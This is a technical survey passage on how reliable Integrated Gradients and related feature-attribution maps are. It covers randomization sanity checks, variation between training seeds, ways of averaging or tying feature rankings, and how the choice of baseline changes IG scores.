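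The gradients of a deep untrained network can be "random" in the sense that they change erratically from one input to the next. This makes them unstable, but each gradient is still faithful to the function that the random weights define. The theory covers only networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expected the shattering to decrease during training, but their result doesn't show what happens when training stops early.

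### Why noise can look like the picture

With a black baseline, and black coded as zero, IG multiplies each pixel's brightness $x_i$ by its average gradient. If the average gradient is pure noise $r_i$, the pixel's score is $x_i r_i$, which is zero where the image is black and tends to be large in magnitude where it is bright. The attribution map for a white digit on a black background therefore looks like a speckled digit.

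In an untrained network, averaging gradients along the path often can't cancel the noise. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums, usually start at zero. In a ReLU network with zero biases, dimming the whole picture doesn't change which neurons are on, so the logit's gradient is the same at every point between black and the full picture, and IG equals input times gradient.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) isolated the effect of the multiplication by leaving out the network. They multiplied each of a set of ImageNet photographs by two different random vectors and compared the two products. They report that the input dominated the product, even when the random vectors changed drastically.

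The network's architecture can also leave a trace of the image, even in the plain gradient. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3×3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neurons around it are on. That pattern stays the same across a uniform region and changes at an edge, so outlines show up in the map even when the filter is random and has learned nothing.

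### The randomization test

An attribution map that resembles the input image could therefore come from a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues designed a randomization test to identify which attribution methods are sensitive to what a network has learned.

The researchers first computed a trained network's attribution map for a picture. They then replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers and recomputed the map for the same picture. They repeated this one layer further down each time until no trained weights were left. For Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, this took 17 stages. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They also tested smaller networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

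They compared each new map with the original in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one of the signed scores and one of their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), a rough measure of visual similarity that compares the average, spread and pattern of small patches. The fourth compared the maps' edge directions.

The plain gradient passed, because its map changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation failed, because its map stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized. IG and input times gradient gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, and the maps still scored as similar to the originals on the two visual measures and the correlation of absolute values. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

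### What the signs hide

In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of IG, disputed the negative findings about the method. They were replying to an earlier workshop paper, by four of the researchers who reported those findings, that compared the absolute values of attributions. They repeated the test on MNIST and traced the high correlations to two choices in the analysis.

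One was to include pixels that are black in both the picture and the baseline. IG gives these pixels a score of zero for any network, and they make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. If two unrelated lists of positive scores share a fraction $q$ of zeros, their expected rank correlation is approximately

$$\frac{3q}{3q + (1-q)^2}.$$

This rank correlation is 0.86 when half the scores are zeros and 0.98 when 80% are. A test that includes black pixels can therefore show almost perfect agreement between two unrelated networks.

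The other choice was to take absolute values. When Sundararajan and Taly excluded black pixels but still ignored signs, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was random, and stayed there. The reason is again the multiplication by brightness. Taking logarithms doesn't change a ranking, and

$$\log|x_i r_i| = \log|x_i| + \log|r_i| .$$

The first term is the same for every network, so even two unrelated networks produce partly similar rankings. Multiplying the pictures by random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424, which is close to where the test levelled off. Keeping the signs reduced the correlation to 0.0.

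They also noticed that heatmap software usually hides the size of the scores by rescaling each map to use the full range of colours. As the MNIST network lost its training, the sum of its IG scores approached zero, because the logit hardly differed any more between the digit and the black baseline. A user could have told from the raw scores that something was wrong.

The reply is convincing for the signed scores, and the full 2018 paper also found that the signed correlation collapsed. But a person looking at an unsigned heatmap can still mistake a random network for a trained one. Sundararajan and Taly agree that visualisation needs more work, and say they haven't shown attribution methods to be trustworthy.

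### How the task affects the result

An attribution method can depend on the network and still produce similar maps before and after randomisation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST picture contains only a digit. A trained network should depend on the digit, but a random network may respond to it too because there is nothing else to respond to, so the two maps could look alike and both be right.

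They therefore built tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should respond to different things. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to recognise the addition and another to recognise the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps highlighted the photograph that determined the label, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both.

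Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now produced clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld didn't test IG, and they judged the maps by looking at examples. Their results weaken the case against guided backpropagation more than they support any method. They note that a test both methods pass may be too weak to distinguish between them.

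### Noise can pass the test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found a more serious problem with using the randomization test to rank methods. The paper compared it with an occlusion test, similar to the deletion test, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The occlusion test replaced the highest-scoring patches of each picture with blurred copies and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, input times gradient and IG on this test, although guided backpropagation had done much worse than those three in the randomization test.

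This is partly because noise scores well in the randomization test. A method that returned a new random map every time would get nearly the lowest possible SSIM, which counts as sensitivity to the weights. Binder and colleagues argue that noisy gradients give the plain gradient the same unearned advantage, and IG a smaller one.

Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers trained. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layers above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Skip connections preserve even more of the trained network. Randomising a layer of ResNet-34, a residual network, left the logits of its 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should change little too.

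They conclude that the test can show whether the weights affect a method's attributions at all, but can't rank two methods that pass. Their occlusion test also has a weakness, since a partly blurred picture is unlike the training data.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the randomisation test. One of their versions averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, and randomises the network's layers from the bottom up. The plain gradient and its smoothed version scored worse in this version, as one would expect if noise had been helping them. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods only shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explains only a small part of the differences.

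Their other version does without similarity measures. It sorts the scores in a map into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative change once all weights are random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the trained network's map and $\hat e$ is the random network's. A rise counts in the method's favour. This assumes that a random network should have a more disordered map. That seems reasonable, since its outputs are less certain, but a method could satisfy it while ranking the trained network's features wrongly.

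*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the original tests to object detectors and found that the explanations for one detector, EfficientDet-D0, passed. Researchers still use randomization tests, including on a weather model in 2026.

### Training on random labels

A network can also be useless after thorough training. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST with shuffled training labels until the networks reached more than 95% training accuracy. The networks did no better than guessing on new pictures, because they had memorised the label of each training picture.

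The researchers then compared these maps with maps from networks trained on the true labels, using the same test pictures. The plain gradient maps changed substantially. The IG maps changed mostly in the signs of their scores, and the shape of the digit remained visible. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for one from a properly trained network.

These networks' gradients reflect a function learned from the data rather than noise left over from initialisation, even if that function is useless for recognising digits. An attribution map can be faithful to that function without showing what makes an image a seven. Agreement with human markings would be an especially misleading standard here, because IG with a black baseline puts every non-zero score on the digit regardless of what the network learned.

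The test shows that learning different labels changes the attributions, but not whether the new scores rank the pixels correctly for the memorising network. Checking that would require removing the highest-ranked pixels and seeing whether that network's output changes.

### Using attributions to find faults

Bad training in practice is usually less extreme than a complete shuffle. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether attribution maps would reveal several faults deliberately introduced into image classifiers.

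To test the effect of mislabelled data, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs after swapping the labels of 10% of the training pictures. It reached 93.2% accuracy in training and 88% on the test set, where a network trained with clean labels reached 94%. They then compared the network's attribution maps for pictures with swapped labels with those from a network trained on the same pictures with the correct labels. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps showed little sign of the fault.

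This result may reflect the network as much as the methods. If the training accuracy counts the swapped labels as correct, a network that ignored all of them would have scored at most 90%. At 93.2%, this network fitted at least about a third of them, but it may have ignored the rest and still recognised birds and dogs in the usual way. If so, a faithful map for those pictures should look normal.

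The layer-by-layer randomisation was also repeated on VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. Attributions from guided backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed when the higher layers were randomised, so they would not reveal a bug that wiped those layers' weights. Unlike IG, these methods alter the backward pass and keep mainly positive contributions.

The test on unfamiliar inputs used 190 Fashion MNIST images. It compared attribution maps from networks trained on other data with maps from a network trained on Fashion MNIST. The table gives the SSIM first and the rank correlation second.

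| Network's training data | IG | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.69, −0.003 | 0.70, 0.001 | 0.81, 0.51 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.70, 0.002 | 0.70, 0.001 | 0.82, 0.08 |
| ImageNet | 0.67, −0.002 | 0.57, −0.002 | 0.80, 0.25 |

IG's maps from a digit classifier that had never seen clothing were fairly similar by SSIM to those from a properly trained clothing classifier, but their pixel rankings were uncorrelated. Multiplication by the input probably explains some of the visual similarity, but not all of it, because the plain gradient shows it too. The lack of rank correlation doesn't make the rankings wrong, since a digit classifier has no reason to use the same pixels as a clothing classifier. In practice, a user normally sees only one map and can't compare it with one from a properly trained network.

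IG and the plain gradient both clearly revealed one fault, a network's reliance on image backgrounds. In one experiment, all the birds were placed in front of a sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest, and the network learned the backgrounds. It classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy. Compared with an ideal map that puts all its weight on the background, IG had an SSIM of 0.70, the plain gradient 0.62, and random noise practically zero.

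People made limited use of this information. The researchers asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers and to rate each classifier's readiness for sale from 1 to 5. Participants saw the predictions with maps from the plain gradient, a smoothed gradient or IG. Those with IG maps gave a median rating of 3 to both the normal classifier and the one that relied on backgrounds. They gave the classifier trained on wrong labels a 1, but mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong. The same was true of the classifier with a reset top layer and the one facing unfamiliar breeds. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people who know less about the subject than these participants knew about dogs might rely more on the maps.

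### Which kind of randomness

An untrained network's attribution scores come from random weights and contain nothing learned from data. In deep networks without skip connections, the scores also change erratically between inputs, as the theory of shattered gradients predicts.

Unlike an untrained network, a network trained on shuffled or partly wrong labels does learn something. The label experiments support only the weaker claim that the scores may be unrelated to the intended task. The background experiment shows that gradients and IG can still identify what a badly trained network relies on.

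Unsigned IG heatmaps can look orderly even when a network's weights are random, because their structure comes from the input image. An orderly heatmap is therefore poor evidence that a network is well trained. Someone checking a suspect network would learn more from its accuracy on held-out data, the signed IG scores and the sum of those scores.

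## Networks that predict alike but rank features differently

Accuracy on held-out data can show that a network has learned its task, but many different networks can reach the same accuracy. Ordinary training brings the outputs at the training points close to the labels, but it sets no target for how the output changes around those points, which is what the gradient measures.

The connection between outputs and gradients can be very loose. Take any smooth function $f$ of one feature and add a small ripple:

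$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + 0.01\sin(100\pi x).$$

The two functions agree exactly at every multiple of 0.01 and never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes differ by up to 3.14. IG averages out most of this difference in slope. With a single feature, completeness makes the IG score equal to the change in output between the baseline and the input, so the two functions' scores can differ by at most 0.02.

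Completeness fixes only the sum of the features' scores. Suppose every training email has as many links ($x_1$) as exclamation marks ($x_2$). Three networks with logits $3x_1$, $3x_2$ and $2x_1 + x_2$ then agree on every training email, and on every held-out email where the two counts are equal. For an email with one link and one exclamation mark, and the empty email as the baseline, IG gives the two features scores of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 1) respectively. Each pair of scores is faithful to its own network. Features in real data rarely match exactly, but when they are strongly correlated, networks with similar predictions can still have very different scores.

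In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas recommends training networks to be smooth, which would remove the ripples. In the email example, a penalty on squared gradients would also favour a weight of 1.5 on each feature. This would make the ranking more stable, although the emails provide no evidence for an equal split over any other.

### Same labels, different gradients

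*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, by Black, Leino and Fredrikson, proves that two classifiers can predict the same label for every input and still have unrelated gradients away from the decision boundary. The proof starts with a two-class classifier whose label is the sign of a score $h(x)$, and any unrelated function $g$ that is continuous, bounded and piecewise differentiable. It then builds a new score that has the same sign as $h$ everywhere and the same gradient as $g$ except within an arbitrarily small distance of the decision boundary.

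The construction divides the input space into regions with a single label each. It adds a constant to $g$ in each positive region to lift it above zero, and subtracts a constant in each negative region to push it below zero. These shifts don't change the gradients. The shifted pieces don't meet at the boundary, so close to it the construction multiplies them by $2d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the distance to the boundary. This brings the score gradually to zero from both sides.

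The spam filter flagged an email when $2x_1 + x_2 > 3$. If $g$ is a tenth of the number of exclamation marks, capped at 1, the construction gives a filter that flags exactly the same emails. But away from the boundary, its gradient is (0, 0.1) for emails with fewer than ten exclamation marks. The original gradient ranked links first for the email with three links and one exclamation mark, but the new gradient for links is zero.

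IG is more reliable in this example because its path from the empty email crosses the boundary. The new score rises steeply there by about 1, and links account for six sevenths of that rise, so IG attributes about 0.86 to links and about 0.24 to the exclamation mark. If the baseline and the input were on the same side of the boundary and far from it, the path would not include the rise, and IG would attribute nothing to links.

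The theorem guarantees the same labels but not the same probabilities. The new filter's score for the three-link email is only slightly above 0.1, which gives a spam probability of about 0.53 instead of 0.982, and the usual training loss would penalise that difference. Two networks that assign the same probabilities throughout a region must also have the same probability gradients there. The theorem also proves only that such a classifier exists, and gives no reason to expect ordinary training to find it.

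Black and colleagues therefore also measured trained networks. For each of five tabular datasets, they trained 500 networks that differed only in their random seed, drew 24 of them, and compared the plain gradients of every pair at the same test inputs. The table shows the average fraction of the five top-ranked features that two networks shared. For comparison, the last column gives the overlap for two inputs to the same network.

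| Dataset | Approximate accuracy | Same input, two networks | Two inputs, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 73% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Seizure | 98% | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Warfarin dosing | 69% | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 82% | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Adult income | 84% | 0.83 | 0.46 |

The most accurate networks, the seizure detectors, had the least stable rankings. Two detectors' rankings for the same recording agreed less than one detector's rankings for two different recordings. The warfarin networks were the least accurate, but typically shared more than three of their top five features. Accuracy isn't comparable across tasks, so these results don't measure the effect of accuracy itself, but they do show that an accurate network doesn't always have a reproducible ranking.

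Even very small changes altered the rankings. When Black and colleagues left one example out of the training data, the top-five overlap was 0.49 on German Credit and 0.25 on the seizure data.

### How noisy image attributions are

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, ran the most direct test of IG. They used three network designs and two sets of photographs, CIFAR10 and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), and trained 30 networks from different random starting weights for each combination. The 30 ResNet18 networks trained on Imagenette all had validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%.

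For each picture, the researchers computed the average attribution map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of every pixel's score across the networks. Their signal-to-noise ratio compares the overall size of the two:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that a typical network's map differs from the average map by as much as the size of the average map. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the six combinations of design and dataset.

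| Method | Lowest SNR | Highest SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.82 | 3.17 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| LIME | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad, applied to IG | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| IG | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Input gradient | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.42 |

IG was less noisy than the plain gradient in every combination, but the noise was always larger than the signal. If the noise in two networks is independent, the cosine similarity of their maps should be roughly $\text{SNR}^2/(1+\text{SNR}^2)$, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. For IG, this gives 0.25 to 0.36. SHAP's lowest SNR is close to the value of about 0.18 that pure noise would produce, because the average of 30 unrelated maps isn't exactly zero.

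Woerl and colleagues found no correlation across Imagenette pictures between the noise in the plain gradient and the quality of the network's prediction. This counts against the idea that ambiguous outputs make gradients noisy. Architecture mattered more. In tests on Fashion MNIST, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio fell as networks got deeper, rose as they got wider, and dropped sharply when the researchers added ReLUs or max-pooling.

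The random choices made during training mattered as well as the starting weights. In a separate comparison, giving every network the same starting weights raised the ratio for plain gradients only from 0.69 to 0.83.

This study used the gradients of logits. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change these gradients without changing the predicted probabilities. Some of the measured noise may therefore be unrelated to the predictions, but we can't tell from the experiment how much.

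### Two tests on text classifiers

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) tested classifiers built on four pretrained Transformer encoders, using four datasets. One test compared two classifiers that differed only in their random initialisation, and the other compared a trained classifier with an untrained one. Both tests measured the overlap between the top quarter of words in each classifier's ranking, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words in both lists by the number that appear in at least one.

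The index is 1 for identical lists and would be about 0.14 for two random selections. If the rankings reflect what the classifiers learned, the index should be close to 1 in the first test and much lower in the second. The paper concludes that such classifiers lack robust explanations.

The second test is weaker than it looks because the researchers re-initialised only the classification head, the small part of the network that turns the encoder's output into a label. The untrained classifier's encoder had still learned a lot about language, so its ranking could reasonably resemble the trained classifier's. Binder and colleagues raised the same objection to randomising only the top layers of an image classifier. The shared encoder also means that comparing the two trained classifiers may understate how much the seed matters.

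*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) avoids the second problem by using ten BERT language models, each pretrained from different random weights. Gradient-based attributions agreed less across these models than those from ALTI, a method the paper proposes that tracks how information from different words mixes through the layers.

Scoring whole sentences instead of words can make attributions more consistent between networks. *More Than Words* (2021) repeated the text-classifier tests this way, and in one setting two trained classifiers agreed exactly on the top quarter of sentences in 53% of cases. Exact agreement is easier with sentences, since a text of four sentences has only one in its top quarter. With IG, sentence scores were usually more stable than word scores between initialisations, but they were no better at distinguishing a trained classifier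 from an untrained one.

### Recent measurements

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the sources of randomness. They trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the training data, only in which neurons dropout switched off, or in all three. They compared the top-ranked features of pairs of networks that predicted the same class. On three tabular datasets, varying the initial weights generally reduced the overlap most, for both IG and plain gradients. The differences were smaller on two image datasets. Shah and colleagues, however, studied input gradients in image classifiers and found that initialisation mattered little on their task.

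Apicella and colleagues also checked whether the best networks agreed more with each other. They kept only networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best network's, and varied that margin from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. On images, this made almost no difference to the overlap. But the CIFAR-10 networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the excluded networks were hardly worse than the others, and the result is little evidence about badly trained networks.

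*What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradients to choose features related to heat stress in corals from very little data. The selected features were more similar between networks with the same initial weights and different training samples than between networks that differed only in their seed. The initial weights influenced the selection more than the data did, so the selected features couldn't serve as biomarkers.

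Feature rankings also seem less stable when features have similar scores. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined networks that plan delivery routes, using four seeds for each variant. The top-ranked stop was the same in only about half of the comparisons, whether the scores came from gradients, IG or DeepLIFT. The paper attributes this to many stops having similar scores and to the networks' narrow margins of about two logits. The most important family of features was more stable, matching in at least 81% of comparisons for some variants but only about 63% for others.

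No attribution method is consistently the most stable. Top-layer Grad-CAM did best in tests by Woerl and colleagues, but in *Signal or noise?* (2026), which tested heart-trace classifiers, its agreement across initialisations varied more than any other method's. SmoothGrad had the highest average correlation in that study, at 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM the lowest, at 0.29. IG isn't always more stable than the plain gradient. Across ten genetics networks in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (2025), the typical standard deviation of a score was about 45% of its mean for IG and 38% for the plain gradient.

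### Averaging over many networks

If the noise is independent between networks, averaging the maps of $n$ networks multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 5.5 for 30 networks and 7 for 50. Woerl and colleagues conclude that tens of networks are enough for an acceptable signal. With 30 networks, IG's ratios would rise to between 3.2 and 4.1, and two separate averages would have a similarity of more than 0.9. SHAP's lowest ratio would only reach about 1.4.

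A good map overall can still leave a close pair of features in doubt. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a formula for the number of models needed to put two features in order:

$$M = \frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

$\Delta$ is the gap between the features' average scores, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores from one model to the next. If the noise is normally distributed, averaging over the number of networks the formula gives reduces the chance of getting the average order wrong to about 5%. For the earlier model with the logit $0.04a + 0.02b$ and an error of 0.05 in each weight, the formula would require 34 networks if the errors came entirely from the training seed. With weights ten times larger and the same errors, it would require only one.

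Averaging wouldn't remove errors caused by a small or unrepresentative training set, because every network would learn from the same data. The averaged ranking could be stable but wrong. An average can also mix incompatible explanations. *EvoXplain* (2025) retrained logistic regressions and random forests on medical and criminal-justice data and found that their explanations often fell into distinct groups, despite high accuracy. If half of a set of email networks used only links and the other half used only exclamation marks, the average map would give both features equal weight, even though no single network used both.

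Apicella and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a measure of spread with every averaged map, such as the standard deviation of each score or how often each feature ranks among the top few. The benefit of averaging depends on the task. *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations* reports that combining explanations raised its consistency score by 0.35 on one dataset and 0.07 on another.

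In the selective ensembles of Black and colleagues, the networks vote on the label, and the ensemble abstains if a statistical test can't separate the top two classes. At the 5% level, an ensemble of five networks always abstains, because even a unanimous vote would arise from coin tosses one time in sixteen. With ten or more networks, no two ensembles gave conflicting labels for any test input. Ensembles of twenty abstained on 16.5% of the German Credit cases and on less than 4% of cases in every other dataset.

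Ordinary averaging alone doubled the agreement between attributions on key measures. Abstaining improved agreement noticeably more where abstentions were common, as on German Credit. This is some evidence that attributions are less stable when networks disagree about an input's label. However, disagreement between networks is different from a near-tie between labels within one network, and the paper cites earlier evidence that confidence scores may not predict such disagreement.

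### Rankings with ties and intervals

Another remedy is to stop ranking features that the networks don't rank consistently. Caraker and colleagues prove that, with collinear features, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking orders every pair of features; this is unrelated to IG's completeness. Suppose training can produce one model that relies more on $a$ and another that relies more on $b$. A faithful ranking must change the order of $a$ and $b$ from one model to the other, but a stable ranking must keep it, so a ranking that is both has to leave the two features tied. Their experiments mainly use SHAP on decision trees, but the proof doesn't depend on the type of model.

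Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, keep a ranking of two features only if every sufficiently accurate model ranks them in the same order. In their example, two features had interchangeable roles in the true function. Four of five small neural networks ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$, and so did the average. The fifth network, which did not, had the second-lowest error of the five. Their method leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unranked relative to each other, but ranks both above the other two features because all five networks did.

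The more networks there are, the less likely they are to all agree. If each network has a 97% chance of ranking one feature above another, 30 independent networks will all agree only 40% of the time. Requiring agreement from 90% of the networks would be less fragile, but it would ignore some valid disagreement. Laberge and colleagues can search all good models of some kinds, including linear models and random forests, but not neural networks, so researchers have to train a sample of networks and hope that it is varied enough.

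Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, give each feature a range of possible ranks, such as second to fifth. They compare features in pairs and construct intervals that together contain all the true ranks with high probability. They designed the method for global importance, meaning a feature's importance across a whole dataset, but it could also apply to IG scores for one input if each trained network counted as an observation. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test the top-ranked features against the sampling noise in SHAP and LIME. IG with fixed settings has no sampling noise, so these tests would not detect ranking changes caused by retraining.

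Individual networks can disagree about a feature's rank even when the interval for its average rank is narrow. In the $0.04a + 0.02b$ example, with a thousand networks it would be almost certain that $a$ ranks first on average, but about 390 of them would still rank $b$ first. A user with only one network needs to know this split as well as the average.

### Which model an averaged map explains

IG is linear in the function it explains. For the same input and baseline,

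$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{IG}_i(F_m) = \mathrm{IG}_i\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}F_m\right).$$

The average of the maps is therefore exactly the map of a model that averages the networks' outputs, whether those outputs are logits or probabilities. Taking absolute values or rescaling each map before averaging breaks the equality.

If a bank makes decisions with one network, an attribution map averaged over several networks explains a model the bank doesn't use. Suppose the bank's network relies entirely on income, while equally accurate networks divide the weight between income and debt. A rejected applicant who saw the averaged map would wrongly conclude that debt counted against them. The single network's map would be faithful, even though retraining could change it. The bank could honestly use the averaged map if it also made its decisions with the averaged model, but it would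 then have to run every network for each application.

Woerl and colleagues consider a different use of attributions, in which a medical researcher might train a classifier on tissue images only to learn which features predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. The researcher doesn't care which network is used, so variation between seeds is noise, and averaging the attribution maps across seeds removes it. The averaged map still depends on the architecture, the training settings and the dataset.

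## How the baseline changes an Integrated Gradients ranking

Even with a single fixed network, a user can change an IG ranking by choosing another baseline. Take the linear model

$$F(a,b) = 2a + b$$

and the input (1, 1), where the output is 3. In a linear model, IG gives each feature its weight times its distance from the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), $a$ scores 2 and $b$ scores 1. With a baseline of (0.9, 0), $a$ scores only 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, while $b$ still scores 1. The ranking reverses, although the model, the input and the gradient are the same.

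Both rankings are correct, because IG explains the difference between two outputs, and the baseline determines one of them. With the baseline (0, 0), IG explains why the output is 3 and not 0, and with (0.9, 0), why it is 3 and not 1.8. Suppose $F$ is a credit score, $a$ is an applicant's income and $b$ is their savings. Income accounts for most of the difference between the applicant's score and that of someone who has neither, while savings account for most of the difference from someone who earns almost as much but has no savings.

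Sundararajan and colleagues defend this dependence on the baseline by noting that people also assign blame by comparing what happened with a case where the supposed cause is absent. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because the user can see what comparison is being made. This advantage disappears if the software fills in a default baseline and the user never learns what comparison it implies.

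### Features that match the baseline

A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline always scores zero, as the black pixels did in the MNIST tests. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale that an image classifier labelled correctly and confidently. With a black baseline, the IG map did not highlight the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour.

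In their medical example, a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of zeros, IG gives blood sugar no importance, because a feature that equals its baseline gets no credit. That rule is sensible when zero means the feature is missing, but zero can also mean dangerously low blood sugar, just as a black pixel can be part of a whale.

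### The output at an unfamiliar baseline

A baseline can also lie far from the training data. Sarpong and Commey point out that the straight path from a zero baseline may then start in a region where training doesn't constrain the gradients.

Suppose $b$ is never below 1 in real data, and a second network computes

$$G(a,b) = 2a + b + 5\max(0,\, 1-b).$$

$F$ and $G$ agree on every realistic input, so ordinary test data cannot distinguish them. At the baseline (0, 0), however, $F$ is 0 and $G$ is 5. For the input (1, 1), IG gives $a$ and $b$ scores of 2 and 1 for $F$, and 2 and −4 for $G$. Completeness holds for both networks and both sets of scores are faithful, but the −4 mostly reflects how $G$ behaves on inputs that never occur. With a baseline of (0, 2), which could be real data, the scores are 2 and −1 for both networks.

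### Neutral baselines and ambiguous inputs

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the prediction is neutral. They say that most networks have a baseline where the output is close to zero, so the scores add up to almost the whole output. If a black image already had a fireboat probability of 0.4, the scores for a photograph with a probability of 0.99 would add up to only 0.59, the difference between the two.

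An undecided classifier with 1,000 classes gives each class a probability of 0.001, which is close to zero. With two classes, it gives each a probability of 0.5 at a neutral baseline. An ambiguous input also gets about 0.5, so the difference in output that Integrated Gradients divides among the features is almost zero, as in the earlier two-class models.

Converting scores to percentages of their total hides how large the scores are. The model with the logit $0.04a + 0.02b$ had scores of 0.010 and 0.005, which become 67% and 33%. The spam filter's scores for an email with one link and one exclamation mark were thirty times larger, at 0.30 and 0.15, but they become the same percentages. When opposing scores nearly cancel, the total is close to zero and the percentages become absurdly large. For example, scores of 0.50 and −0.49 become 5,000% and −4,900%.

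With many classes, the total that IG distributes can be large even when the input is ambiguous. Suppose a 1,000-class network assigns a probability of 0.5 each to albatross and fulmar. With a neutral baseline, IG on the albatross probability still distributes 0.499. But this explains why the network favours albatross compared with having no preference among the classes, while the user probably wants to know what separates the two birds. *GANMEX* addresses that question by using a generative network to produce a baseline from the rival class, in this case a realistic picture of a fulmar.

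Two baselines can both produce a neutral output and still rank the features differently. If the logit is $F = 2a + b$, the baselines $(a, b) = (0, 0)$ and $(0.5, -1)$ both give a probability of 0.5. For the input $(1, 1)$, the scores for $a$ and $b$ are 2 and 1 with the first baseline, but 1 and 2 with the second.

### Shifting the inputs

In 2019, Pieter-Jan Kindermans, Sara Hooker and colleagues published a test that shows the baseline's role in another way. They added a constant shift $m$ to the input image and adjusted the network's first-layer biases to cancel it. The new network computes $F_m(x) = F(x-m)$, so its output for the shifted image is the same as the original network $F$'s output for the original image.

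One might expect the attributions to stay the same too. But if we add 2 to $b$ in the linear example, the new model is $2a + b - 2$ and the input is (1, 3). With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are now 2 and 3, so $b$ ranks first. The baseline has stayed at zero while the data moved, and zero no longer means what it did. If the baseline moves as well, to (0, 2), the scores are 2 and 1 again. This holds for any differentiable network and any shift:

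$$\mathrm{IG}_i(F_m;\ x+m,\ x'+m) = \mathrm{IG}_i(F;\ x,\ x').$$

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, repeated the test with shifts of 0.5. A baseline of zeros failed when every pixel shifted equally. A "black" baseline passed because Tan defined black as the lowest value in the current image, which shifts with the image. The zero baseline also passed when Tan shifted it along with the image.

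Tan reports that a cross-shaped shift changed the explanations even when the baseline received the same shift, and suggests treating the shifted model as an entirely new one. The equation above doesn't support this suggestion, because it also holds for a cross-shaped $m$ if the biases cancel the shift exactly. Tan bases this argument on a plot of the model's entropy for images in which every pixel has the same value, and such images can't represent a cross-shaped shift.

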